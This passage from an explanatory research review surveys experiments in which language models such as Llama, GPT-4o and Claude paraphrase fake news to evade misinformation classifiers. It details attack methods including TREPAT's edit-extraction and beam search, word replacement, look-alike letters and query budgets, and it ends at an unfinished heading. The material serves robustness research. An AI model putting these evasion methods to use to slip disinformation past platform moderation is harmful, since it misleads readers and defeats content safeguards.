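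In the lie-detection experiment, one unguided paraphrase by Llama 3.3 got 35% of confidently detected lies past the classifier. Against fake-news classifiers, one unguided paraphrase has ranged from nearly harmless to quite damaging, depending on the rewriting model, the training data, and whether the researchers paraphrased the real articles as well as the fake ones.

### Seventeen classifiers and three paraphrasers

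*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) reports the broadest experiment, which tested 17 classifiers. Twelve combined one of four older methods (decision trees, random forests, logistic regression or support vector machines) with one of three ways of turning words into numbers. Two were small neural networks, and three were the language models BERT, T5 and Llama. The paraphrases came from GPT, Llama and Pegasus (an older Google model designed for summarising), which received no information from the classifiers.

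The paper doesn't specify which version of Llama it used. It mentions only a "Llama API" and cites Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA, so its results may not apply to Llama 3.

Das and Dodge paraphrased both the real and the fake items in two datasets. One has 5,524 real and 5,030 fake items about COVID-19. The other, LIAR, has about 12,800 short statements by politicians, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact graded on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

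The scores below are F1 scores averaged over both classes. For a single class, such as "fake", F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of texts labelled fake that really are fake, and recall R is the share of fake texts that the classifier labels fake. On the COVID-19 data, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the averaged scores are almost identical to accuracy.

| Classifier (COVID-19 data, F1) | Originals | GPT paraphrases | Llama paraphrases | Pegasus paraphrases |
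|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Support vector machine, weighted word counts | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Decision tree, plain word counts | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.842 |

Every classifier did worse on every set of paraphrases, but usually not by much. Llama's paraphrases lowered scores by an average of 3 points. Pegasus's paraphrases lowered scores the most for 15 of the 17 classifiers, and Llama's did for the other two, both decision trees. The classifier built on Llama lost 1.2 points on Llama's paraphrases, less than any other classifier.

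The support vector machine performed well using word counts, so vocabulary alone must be enough to classify most of these posts. A paraphrase of a post about vaccines or lockdowns has to keep many of the same topic words, which may explain why the losses were small.

### How many paraphrases got through

The attack success rate is the share of correct verdicts that paraphrasing makes wrong, so it can differ from the 2.8-point fall in F1. Suppose BERT classifies 1,000 posts and gets 930 of the originals and 902 of the Llama paraphrases right. That is a net loss of 28 correct verdicts, but paraphrasing may also have corrected some of the 70 original mistakes. If it corrected none, 28 of the 930 attacks succeeded, or 3.0%. If it corrected all 70, 98 attacks succeeded, or 10.5%. At least 89% of the attacks therefore failed. For Pegasus, the same calculation gives a success rate between 5.7% and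 13.2%.

These figures cover both classes, though, and someone spreading fake news doesn't benefit when a real post is mislabelled as fake. BERT's precision and recall on Llama's paraphrases were both 0.902, which suggests that its errors were spread fairly evenly between real and fake posts. The split isn't always even. In *Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?*, Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B paraphrase COVID-19 posts and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether each post was disinformation. On 800 posts, half of them fake, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 72% to 68%, but its F1 on the fake posts fell from 0.65 to 0.54. Together, these numbers imply that it caught about half of the original fakes and less than two fifths of the paraphrased ones. It also wrongly flagged fewer real posts, which limited the drop in accuracy.

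On LIAR, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. The 17 classifiers averaged 23.7% accuracy on the original statements, 24.2% on Llama's paraphrases, 24.0% on GPT's and 22.5% on Pegasus's. Always answering "half true" would have scored about 21% on the originals. Ten classifiers did slightly better on Llama's paraphrases than on the originals, six did worse, and one stayed the same. Accuracy is a safer measure than F1 here because the published F1 scores appear to weight the classes differently for most of the results on original statements. The classifiers were wrong about three times out of four, so they gave few correct answers that paraphrasing could change, and rewording can easily turn a wrong answer into a right one. The LIAR results are therefore weak evidence of how well a good classifier would resist paraphrasing.

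### Newer rewriters and longer articles

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, found much larger effects with newer models, none of them Llama. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrote the same 1,000 fake political articles once, without feedback. Mehdiyev then kept the 906 articles whose false claim survived in all three versions. The four target classifiers were trained only on human-written articles, and the real articles in the test were also human-written.

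| Classifier (F1 on the fake class) | Original fakes | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

Every test used the same real articles, so each classifier's number of false alarms was fixed, and the share of fakes it missed can be estimated. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, missed at most 3% of the original fakes but about 40% of Claude's rewrites. The support vector machine had the most trouble with GPT-4o's rewrites but missed only about 12% of them. One paraphrase can therefore do about as much damage as Llama 3.3 did to the lie detector, but only with certain pairs of rewriter and classifier.

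The dataset probably made the attack easier. Its real articles are mainstream political reporting from 2016 and 2017, and its fakes come from hyperpartisan publishers, so a classifier can do very well by learning the difference in house style. All three models removed much of that style. They roughly halved the rate of exclamation marks, shortened sentences by 26% to 32%, and cut the use of words such as "definitely" and "certainly" by 35% to 50%.

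The results from only four classifiers are weak evidence for or against Mehdiyev's conclusion that larger classifiers are no safer. RoBERTa has more parameters than DeBERTa by the paper's own figures (355 million against 304 million), although Mehdiyev describes DeBERTa as the largest of the four.

### BERTScore and its blind spot

To measure how well the paraphrases had kept their meaning, Das and Dodge used BERTScore, which compares two texts in four steps:

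1. BERT converts each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
3. For each token of the paraphrase it keeps the best match in the original, and averages these values to get precision. It does the same for each token of the original to get recall.
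4. It combines the two into an F1 score with the formula 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the original is "The vaccine is dangerous" and the rewrite is "The vaccine is not dangerous". If each of the four original words has a match with a similarity of 0.95 (an invented figure, like the others here), recall is 0.95. The same four words match equally well in the rewrite, but the best match for "not" is only 0.60, so precision is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60)/5 = 0.88 and the final score is 0.91. The score is high even though the sentences make opposite claims, because four of the five words match and BERTScore gives no special weight to the word that reverses the meaning.

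GPT's paraphrases had the highest BERTScores on both datasets. On the COVID-19 posts, Llama's were only 0.34 standard deviations lower, while Pegasus's were 1.78 below GPT's and 1.47 below Llama's. Pegasus fooled the classifiers most often, but its paraphrases were also the least similar to the originals. Some of them may have changed a post's claims, in which case the classifier's "wrong" label may have been correct. Das and Dodge didn't have people check the paraphrases, so it's unclear how often this happened.

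Das and Dodge also found paraphrases whose sentiment had changed although their BERTScore was high. A sentiment analyser gave each text a positive score P and a negative score N, and they defined the shift as

S = (P − N for the original) − (P − N for the paraphrase).

A negative S means the paraphrase is more positive than the original. P − N always lies between −1 and 1, so if S is above 1 or below −1, the overall sentiment must have switched between positive and negative. This happened in about 0.45% of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 data. In about 6.86%, the shift was larger than 0.5 in either direction. Das and Dodge consider a reversal more likely than not in these cases, but that doesn't follow from the size alone. A text that goes from −0.9 to −0.3 has shifted by 0.6 and is still negative. They give percentages only for GPT and describe the pattern for Llama and Pegasus as similar.

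### Whether the reworded text is still fake

Fake news is still fake news if only its tone changes, but tone and content are hard to separate. "Doctors admit the vaccine is a deadly fraud" and "Doctors have raised serious questions about the vaccine's safety" differ in both tone and what they assert. A change in sentiment can therefore be a sign that the claim has changed, and neither BERTScore nor a sentiment analyser can distinguish this from a change in tone alone.

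Nichani and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make a post more convincing while keeping its content the same. The post warned that infected smokers might breathe out droplets carrying the coronavirus. It cited no research, but Llama wrote that "research suggests" infected people may spread the virus this way. The researchers also compared how often different types of words appeared before and after rewriting. In 5,854 of 8,880 posts, the patterns were very similar for both rewriting models and both sets of instructions, but the researchers still found factual errors when they read some of the rewrites. They therefore reviewed the rewrites by hand before choosing the 800 posts for the detection test.

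Mehdiyev automated this check. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each rewrite had kept the false claim, and they approved at least 99% of the rewrites from each model. Lost claims therefore probably don't explain the results, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were judges as well as rewriters. The judges could only answer "preserved" or "not preserved", so their verdicts are weak evidence about smaller changes, such as an invented reference to research.

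### Did the change in tone cause the errors?

Das and Dodge suggest that shifts in sentiment may explain why classifiers misclassify paraphrases. The idea came from two examples they examined with LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME removes words from a text, records how the classifier's output changes, and estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction.

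In one example, BERT correctly classified a post as fake, and the words "hoax", "covid", "misinformation" and "avoid" had large weights. Llama's paraphrase used milder phrases such as "verify accuracy" and "essential tip", and BERT labelled it real. Amazon's sentiment service scored the original 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the paraphrase 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive, so S = (0.01 − 0.58) − (0.21 − 0.08) = −0.70. This example seems unusual, since only about 7% of GPT's paraphrases shifted by more than 0.5, although that figure came from a different sentiment analyser.

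In the other example, GPT introduced the phrase "not known to" when paraphrasing a LIAR statement, and a neural network misclassified the result. Das and Dodge think the phrase made the statement sound doubtful. But the network was right only about a quarter of the time on LIAR, so this error may not need a specific explanation.

Two hand-picked examples can't establish that sentiment shift causes the failures. In the Llama example, the paraphrase also removed the word "hoax", which may be a strong clue in COVID-19 posts regardless of its sentiment. A better test would compare error rates between paraphrases with large and small sentiment shifts. Das and Dodge published the texts with their sentiment scores, so anyone could run this test with a classifier. They say a more comprehensive study is needed. The abstract of the later conference version, *The Role of Sentiment Shift* (2026), is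 a little more cautious than the original. It mentions a "possible sentiment shift" and the problem with BERTScore, but no longer calls the shift a possible reason for the failures.

An experiment that changed sentiment on purpose provides better evidence. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news articles in positive, negative and neutral tones, with instructions to keep the facts. Their implementation uses Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, whether the emotion was positive or negative. Changing the tone reduced their performance considerably.

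All three versions were rewrites, so the difference between the neutral and emotional ones is better evidence of tone's effect than the drop from the originals, which also includes the effect of rewording. Tahmasebi and colleagues also propose a way to train classifiers to ignore sentiment, which a later section covers with the other defences.

Their result fits the Llama example, in which an angry post became mostly neutral and passed as real. But tone can't explain everything. In Mehdiyev's experiment, Gemini made the fake articles more neutral on average, while Claude made them more negative. Claude's rewrites still hurt DeBERTa's performance the most, so other changes in style must have outweighed the tone. Sentiment probably causes some errors, but nobody has shown that it causes most errors after an ordinary paraphrase.

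### Machine style mistaken for falsehood

In all these experiments, the classifier was supposed to separate true articles from false ones. But if the fake articles are machine-written and the real ones are human-written, it can succeed by recognising machine writing. Authorship is then a confound, because it varies with truth and the test results don't show which of the two the classifier uses.

*Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026) tests for this confound by evaluating seven classifiers on three datasets in two phases. In Phase 1, the real articles are the human originals, and the fake ones have passed through a chain of language models, each rewording the last one's output. In Phase 2, the real articles pass through the same chains, so both classes are in the same register (the style typical of a particular kind of writing). The classifiers are not retrained between phases. The abstract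 doesn't name the models in the chains, so it's unclear whether Llama 3 was among them.

One unguided paraphrase lowered AUC on the WELFake dataset from about 99% to about 62%, and the largest classifiers performed close to chance. The effect was mild on IFND and nearly zero on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news.

A classifier's AUC could fall this far if it gave every machine-written text a score of 0.9 and every human-written text a score of 0.1, whether or not the text was true. In Phase 1, every fake article would score higher than every real one, so the AUC would be a perfect 1. In Phase 2, every article would score 0.9, so the classifier couldn't rank them and the AUC would be 0.5. The WELFake classifiers' AUCs in Phase 2 were between these two values.

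Rewriting errors alone seem unlikely to explain the drop in AUC from 0.99 to 0.62. The chains may have introduced false claims into some of the real articles, which would make their labels wrong. If such articles scored the same as fakes, a fake would outrank them half the time. About three quarters of the real articles would then have to become false to lower the AUC that far, which seems far too many.

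It is less certain that machine style is the cause. A classifier can learn to associate machine style with falsehood only if many of the fake articles in its training data are machine-written. If they are human-written, a more natural explanation is that the classifier learned the publishers' house styles, and the chains erased those of the real articles too. Either way, the 99% in Phase 1 mostly did not measure how well the classifiers recognise falsehood.

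The confound also means that a failed attack doesn't necessarily show that a classifier is robust. A classifier that treats machine style as a sign of falsehood will catch nearly all machine-paraphrased fakes, but it will also flag real articles that a journalist has edited with a language model. Researchers can detect this problem only by paraphrasing real articles too.

Das and Dodge paraphrased both the real and the fake posts with Llama, so recognising Llama's style would not have helped BERT reach its F1 of 0.902. This makes their modest results more informative. The COVID-19 data therefore seem to resemble GossipCop more than WELFake, in that the useful clues survive paraphrasing. Those clues could still be topics or favourite words rather than signs of whether a post is true. Mehdiyev paraphrased only the fake articles, so that experiment shows what happens when only the writers of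 fake news use a language model.

Linguists had raised a similar concern about human-written news. Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve (2025), in *Veracity and register in fake news analysis*, argue that researchers who compare real and fake news need to control for register when they build their datasets. A dataset that compares newspaper reports with angry blog posts has the same problem, even if it contains no machine-written text.

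### Human and machine text in training

The bias against machine-written news has been known since 2023, when Su, Zhuo and colleagues published *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained ten classifiers on human-written real news and on fake news by both people and ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the classifiers caught 98% to almost 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. The classifiers also did much worse on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased than on the human-written originals, often calling the paraphrases fake. This shows that they had learned to treat machine-written text as suspicious, and that they didn't catch more of ChatGPT's fakes just because ChatGPT was bad at writing fake news.

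Su, Cardie and Nakov (2024), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, then varied the training data to see how this shortcut arises. They used four kinds of article: real and fake news by people, fake news by ChatGPT, and real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The results for RoBERTa-large show how readily the shortcut forms, and that it can work in either direction:

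- With only paraphrased real news and human-written fakes in the training data, the classifier caught just 4.4% of ChatGPT's fakes. It had learned that machine-written text is real.
- Once a third of the training fakes came from ChatGPT, it caught 98.0% of them.
- With an even mix of human and machine text in the real class, but only machine-written fakes, it caught just 26.2% of the human-written fakes.

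A classifier that relied on machine style alone would label the same share of machine-written articles fake whether they were true or not. If it detected 95% of the machine-written fakes, it would also mislabel 95% of the paraphrased real articles, so its accuracy on those would be 5%. When Su, Cardie and Nakov trained a classifier on human-written real news and many machine-written fakes, its accuracy on paraphrased real news fell sharply but stayed above the level expected from style alone. The classifier was therefore using some information besides the source of the text.

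Training on human-written articles alone gave the most balanced results on the celebrity news, and the classifier did almost as well on ChatGPT's articles as on human ones. A classifier trained without machine-written text can't learn to associate it with real or fake news. The results agree with the near-zero effect on GossipCop in the later experiment, which used articles from the same collection.

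Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training a classifier only on human-written text if it will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on, and adding some machine-written text if it will be used on other kinds. When they moved the RoBERTa trained only on human-written text from celebrity news to political news, its accuracy on human-written real articles fell by 52 percentage points. When the training data had equal numbers of all four kinds of article, accuracy still fell by 44 points.

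Training only on human-written articles doesn't protect classifiers against paraphrase attacks, however. Mehdiyev's classifiers were also trained this way, and DeBERTa still missed about two in five of Claude's rewrites. Nothing in their training linked machine-written text to fake news, and the rewrites no longer had the partisan style that the classifiers had used to detect the original articles.

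## Misinformation classifiers: breaking a paraphrase into small edits

A paraphrase usually changes most of the phrases in a text, but a classifier's decision may depend on only one or two of them. Most attacks on misinformation classifiers have replaced a few words at a time and checked the score after each change. In a 2024 contest between such attacks, word replacement did best, and one team got poor results with Llama 3 paraphrases. Two of the contest's organisers later helped develop TREPAT, which splits a language model's paraphrases into small edits and searches for the few that change the classifier's decision.

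### The CheckThat! 2024 contest

CheckThat! is a series of research contests on misinformation, held at the European conference CLEF. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe the contest on robustness. Six teams received the same texts and the same target classifiers, and had to turn the texts into adversarial examples. There were five domains, with about 400 to 600 texts in each:

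- **Biased news:** whole articles, labelled by whether the website is hyperpartisan.
- **Propaganda:** single sentences from news articles, labelled by whether they use a technique such as name-calling or flag-waving.
- **Fact-checking:** a claim together with passages from Wikipedia that either support or refute it.
- **Rumours:** Twitter threads, labelled by whether the first post came from a reliable source.
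- **COVID-19:** tweets, labelled by whether they support a known false claim about the disease.

No amount of rewording changes whether an article came from a hyperpartisan website, but changing a single digit can make a false claim true.

The three target classifiers in each domain were a BiLSTM (a small neural network trained from scratch), BERT, and RoBERTa (a refined version of BERT). The organisers had also trained the RoBERTa classifier on successful attacks. Teams could see each classifier's numerical scores as well as its predicted labels, and they could send unlimited queries.

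### The BODEGA score

The organisers ranked the entries by BODEGA score, which comes from Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. Each rewritten text gets a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = success × semantic similarity × character similarity

Success is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a language model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Its training included contradictions, so it should handle an inserted "not" better than BERTScore does. Character similarity is 1 − d/n, where n is the length of the longer text and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

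If a rewrite changes the classifier's verdict and has similarities of 0.8 and 0.9, it scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the verdict stays the same, the rewrite scores 0, however similar it is to the original. An attack that scores 0.72 on 60 texts and 0 on the other 40 averages 0.43.

Researchers more often set a minimum similarity and measure how far accuracy falls, as Morris and colleagues did. Przybyła and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a minimum, because nobody knows how many words an attacker can swap before a news article loses its credibility.

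The BODEGA score counts any change of verdict as a success, even if the original verdict was wrong or a credible text is now labelled as misinformation. The success rates in this section therefore differ from the attack success rate defined earlier, which covers only texts that the classifier originally got right. The difference is small for fact-checking, where BERT had an F1 of 0.94, but could be larger for propaganda, where its F1 was 0.64.

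Character similarity penalises paraphrases for looking different from the original, even if they mean the same thing. This makes sense for attacks that swap letters for look-alikes, which rely on readers not noticing the swaps, but less sense for a reworded post, whose readers have never seen the original.

### Why word replacement won

A team called OpenFact won with an average BODEGA score of 0.75, and TextTrojaners came second with 0.71. BERT-Attack, which the organisers included for comparison, averaged 0.43. Both leading teams replaced words. OpenFact tried several attacks in sequence, moving to the next when one failed. The team's paper, *Combining Multiple Attack Methods for Effective Adversarial Text Generation* (2024), lists BERT-Attack and TextFooler among these attacks. TextTrojaners used RoBERTa to suggest replacements.

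Replacing one word can be enough to change a classifier's decision. In an example from the BODEGA paper, a classifier was 95% confident that a sentence about "the hysteria of the left" was propaganda. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions of the sentence and changed the decision by replacing the opening word "Despite" with "Given". The edited sentence is still propaganda because it keeps the loaded phrase.

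Przybyła and colleagues attribute the advantage of local edits to the number of candidates they offer. In their tests, Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrase network used only about 12 queries per text, while word-replacement attacks used dozens to thousands. The network still changed the verdict on 82% of the biased-news articles, more than TextFooler's 77%. But its successful rewrites had presumably lost most of the article, since their semantic similarity was 0.09 and their character similarity 0.02. As a result, the network's BODEGA score rounded to 0.00.

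The lack of a query limit also helped the leading teams. Against RoBERTa, TextTrojaners needed an average of 15,458 queries per rumour thread, which would take about ten months at 50 queries a day.

### Llama 3 as a paraphraser in the contest

Only the third-placed team, TurQUaz, tried rephrasing whole texts with a language model. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024) report asking Llama 3 8B to paraphrase the fact-checking texts at about the same length. The paraphrases changed BERT's classification of 38% of the texts, but the BODEGA score was only 0.066. The score was low partly because character similarity was only 0.40. Semantic similarity was also just 0.43, so the score would still have been only about 0.16 without the character factor.

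TurQUaz also asked Llama 3 for adversarial examples directly and had a Mistral model check them. This raised the success rate to 50% but lowered semantic similarity to 0.31. For its official entry, the team used a genetic algorithm instead of language models. The algorithm made many random changes, splitting words with a space or swapping letters for look-alikes, then kept the best and combined them. This attack changed every BERT verdict in the fact-checking domain and had a BODEGA score of 0.74.

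The comparison is not a fair test of Llama 3's potential, because the paraphrases needed only about two queries per text, while the genetic algorithm needed 71 and used them to find out what worked. Changing 38% of verdicts with almost no feedback is a fairly strong result if the paraphrases still deserved their original labels, but the low semantic similarity suggests that many did not. Llama 3 had to reword the claim and all the evidence together, and small language models often leave things out when they rewrite long passages.

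### What human raters thought of the winners

The organisers then had people check 100 successful examples from each team, all from the fact-checking domain. One contestant and one organiser rated each example, and a third person settled disagreements. The table compares their ratings with the automatic scores for attacks on RoBERTa in the same domain.

| Team | Main method | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to raters |
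|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replacing or deleting words | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Splitting words, look-alike letters | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replacing words | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Replacing words or letters | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |

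The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores had the lowest human ratings. Multiplying the share of changed verdicts by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning gives a rough rate of valid successes. That rate is 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 50% for SINAI, but only 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners.

TextTrojaners later examined what had gone wrong. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that 63% of their examples had changed the meaning and another 30% were nonsense. RoBERTa's suggestions, like BERT's, fit the sentence but may not keep its meaning. Deleting words probably caused most of the nonsense.

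In a later test of BERT-Attack, one such edit produced a worthless success. The original claim was that the film *The Disaster Artist* "is 8 years old", and the evidence gave its premiere as March 2017. BERT-Attack changed the 8 to a 1. The dataset dates from 2018, so the edit made the false claim true, and a good classifier should have changed its verdict. BLEURT evidently doesn't penalise such changes enough.

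The human ratings also have limits. Small changes matter most in fact-checking, so word replacement would probably have done better on news articles. The raters judged only meaning, and a post full of odd-looking letters or broken words may keep its meaning but still make readers suspicious. A platform could also convert many look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before classifying the text.

### How TREPAT works

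The contest left two problems for anyone who wanted a realistic attack. Word replacement needed too many queries, and it often changed the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues designed TREPAT to reduce both problems by taking the replacements from paraphrases of the whole sentence. They published it at the EMNLP conference in 2025. It has four stages:

1. **Split.** TREPAT separates the claim from the evidence, where there is any, and divides the text into sentences. It splits long sentences further at commas, dashes and similar marks, but keeps the pieces at least 60 characters long, because the language model tended to lose the meaning of shorter ones.
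2. **Rephrase.** A language model writes several versions of each fragment.
3. **Extract the differences.** The program aligns each version with the original word by word and records every stretch that differs as a separate edit. It discards edits that only add or only delete words, and those that change more than two thirds of the fragment or a third of the whole text.
4. **Search.** TREPAT applies edits to the original text, singly at first and then in combination, and sends each variant to the classifier. After each round it keeps the five variants that have lowered the score for the original class the most, and builds on those. If it runs out of edits before the verdict changes, it has the language model rephrase the best variant so far.

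The method of keeping a few leading candidates at each step is called beam search, and TREPAT's developers took the idea from TextTrojaners.

The sentence about food prices from the first section shows why the third stage helps. In Gemma 2B's paraphrase of "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent", the program finds three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". Applying one, two or all three of these edits gives seven possible rewrites, including the full paraphrase.

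Suppose a classifier gives the original sentence a misinformation score of 0.80, with a threshold of 0.5 (these scores are invented). "Surge in" alone lowers the score to 0.70, "has caused" to 0.60, and "unease" only to 0.79. TREPAT then adds "surge in" to the variant with "has caused", and the score falls to 0.48, which changes the verdict after four queries on altered versions. The altered sentence keeps the word "discontent". The full paraphrase might also have worked, but replacing that word with "unease" would have changed the meaning unnecessarily.

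Small edits also raise the BODEGA score. The full paraphrase has a character similarity of about 0.6 to the original, compared with 0.91 for the version that changes only "rise of".

TREPAT cannot try every combination of edits for longer texts, because twenty independent edits can be combined in more than a million ways and it normally makes at most 50 queries. It may therefore miss the smallest set of edits that would work.

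### Six rewriting models, with little between them

Przybyła and colleagues compared six instruction-tuned models as rewriters, including three from the Llama 3 family. Each model rewrote 400 texts from every domain except COVID-19. The table gives each model's BODEGA score, averaged over four target classifiers: the BiLSTM, BERT, and two versions of Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Rewriting model | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Biased news |
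|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.138 | 0.169 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.223 | 0.306 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.242 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.254 | 0.304 | 0.129 | 0.141 |

Model size made little difference. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did best on rumours and biased news and had the highest average over the four domains (0.209, against 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B). Only Gemma 2 2B did clearly worse.

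A likely reason is that the language model's task in TREPAT is easy. The model only has to suggest alternative phrases for a short fragment, which even a 1B model can do, and the classifier's scores determine which ones the attack uses. But the table doesn't show that small models write equally good paraphrases, because it gives only the combined score, which doesn't measure fluency and, as the contest showed, can miss changes of meaning.

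The models performed similarly, so the researchers chose OLMo 7B for the rest of their experiments because its developers had been more open about how they built it. The results below are therefore evidence about TREPAT, but only indirect evidence about Llama 3.

The choice of instructions made a modest difference. OLMo did best when asked for a style unlike the original's. Informal rewrites worked best for news, propaganda and encyclopaedia text, and formal ones for Twitter threads. On biased news, the informal style raised the BODEGA score from 0.142 to 0.178, with almost no change in semantic similarity. A classifier has probably seen few chatty news articles during training.

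### Fifty queries and the length of the text

The main experiment tested the version of TREPAT described above, which applies small edits, and a simpler version that skips the last two stages and inserts each rephrased fragment whole. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's classification within 50 queries, with BODEGA scores in brackets.

| Domain | Average words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, small edits |
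|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% (0.23) | 56% (0.16) | 39% (0.23) |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% (0.23) | 64% (0.38) | 44% (0.33) |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% (0.03) | 17% (0.10) | 14% (0.12) |
| Biased news | 709 | 0% (0.00) | 30% (0.26) | 19% (0.17) |

On single sentences, the older method, BERT-Attack, did about as well as TREPAT's small edits. On news articles, it never succeeded. BERT-Attack starts by removing each word in turn to find the most influential ones, so in a 700-word article it reaches the query limit before changing anything. With unlimited queries, the same attack had changed 96% of BERT's verdicts on biased news, using 648 queries per article. Przybyła and colleagues also tried a version that picks words at random, so it can start replacing them immediately. It changed 11% of the verdicts on articles, well below either version of TREPAT.

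The rumour threads were harder to attack than the longer news articles, so difficulty doesn't depend only on length. A thread contains many posts by different people, and each may hold a clue to whether the story is a rumour, so an attacker has to change more of the posts.

Whole rewrites changed more verdicts than small edits in every domain and needed fewer queries (25 against 34 per text in fact-checking), but they strayed further from the original. For propaganda, successful whole rewrites had an average semantic similarity of 0.54 and a character similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 for small edits, so they got a lower BODEGA score despite succeeding more often. For news articles, the semantic similarities were 0.90 for whole rewrites and 0.94 for small edits, mainly because most of each article stayed the same. TREPAT rewrites one fragment at a time, so a "whole rewrite"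 of an article may change only a small part of it. The successful ones had a character similarity of 0.98 to the originals, and the attack changed the verdict on 30% of articles.

The results for the other three target classifiers were broadly similar. One of the two versions of TREPAT had or tied for the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of domain and classifier. The exception was propaganda with the larger Gemma as the target, where BERT-Attack scored highest.

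Larger classifiers were not consistently harder to attack. In fact-checking, whole rewrites changed 79% of the BiLSTM's predictions, 64% of BERT's and 55% of the larger Gemma's. In propaganda detection, they changed 75% for both the BiLSTM and the larger Gemma, but 56% for BERT. In earlier tests of word- and character-level attacks, Gemma was also more vulnerable than BERT in some domains.

The best attack depends on the query limit. With limits of 10, 50 and 100, both versions of TREPAT had higher average BODEGA scores than the older attacks, but at 250 the TextTrojaners attack scored higher. TREPAT's advantage therefore falls within the range its developers consider realistic, 10 to 100 posts a day. Their comparison somewhat favours TREPAT, because they adapted BERT-Attack to a tight limit but only reduced the settings of the TextTrojaners attack. They acknowledge that better tuning might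 improve the TextTrojaners attack.

A limit per text also does not account for attackers that learn from earlier texts. XARELLO, an earlier attack by Przybyła and colleagues, learns from its successes and failures against one classifier and then needs fewer queries for each new text. In fact-checking and biased news, its practice phase goes through 3,200 texts twenty times, with up to 25 attempts per text each time, for a total of up to 1.6 million queries. An organised propaganda operation with many accounts might manage part of this, but it would have to start again whenever the platform updated its classifier.

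### Human judgements of meaning and naturalness

The contest had shown that automatic similarity scores were unreliable, so Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare TREPAT's output with that of the strongest older attack for each classifier and domain, usually a version of BERT-Attack. The 350 comparisons covered only texts on which both attacks had succeeded. The linguists didn't know which attack had produced which version.

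| Share of clear preferences for TREPAT | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Biased news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning better | 64% | 66% | 69% | 75% |
| Sounds more natural | 53% | 40% | 52% | 59% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better in every domain. The results for naturalness are less clear. When both linguists rated the same pair and each had a preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning but only 63% on naturalness, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures for rumours and biased news are also based on only 41 and 44 pairs, respectively.

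These ratings are relative, which limits what we can infer from them about valid successes. In the contest, raters found that only 7% to 14% of examples from three word-replacement attacks kept their meaning. An attack could easily do better than that and still change the meaning most of the time. Nobody counted how many of TREPAT's successes kept their true labels, so the 64% success rate in fact-checking is an upper limit on the rate of valid successes, which may be much lower.

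### Repeated and missing words

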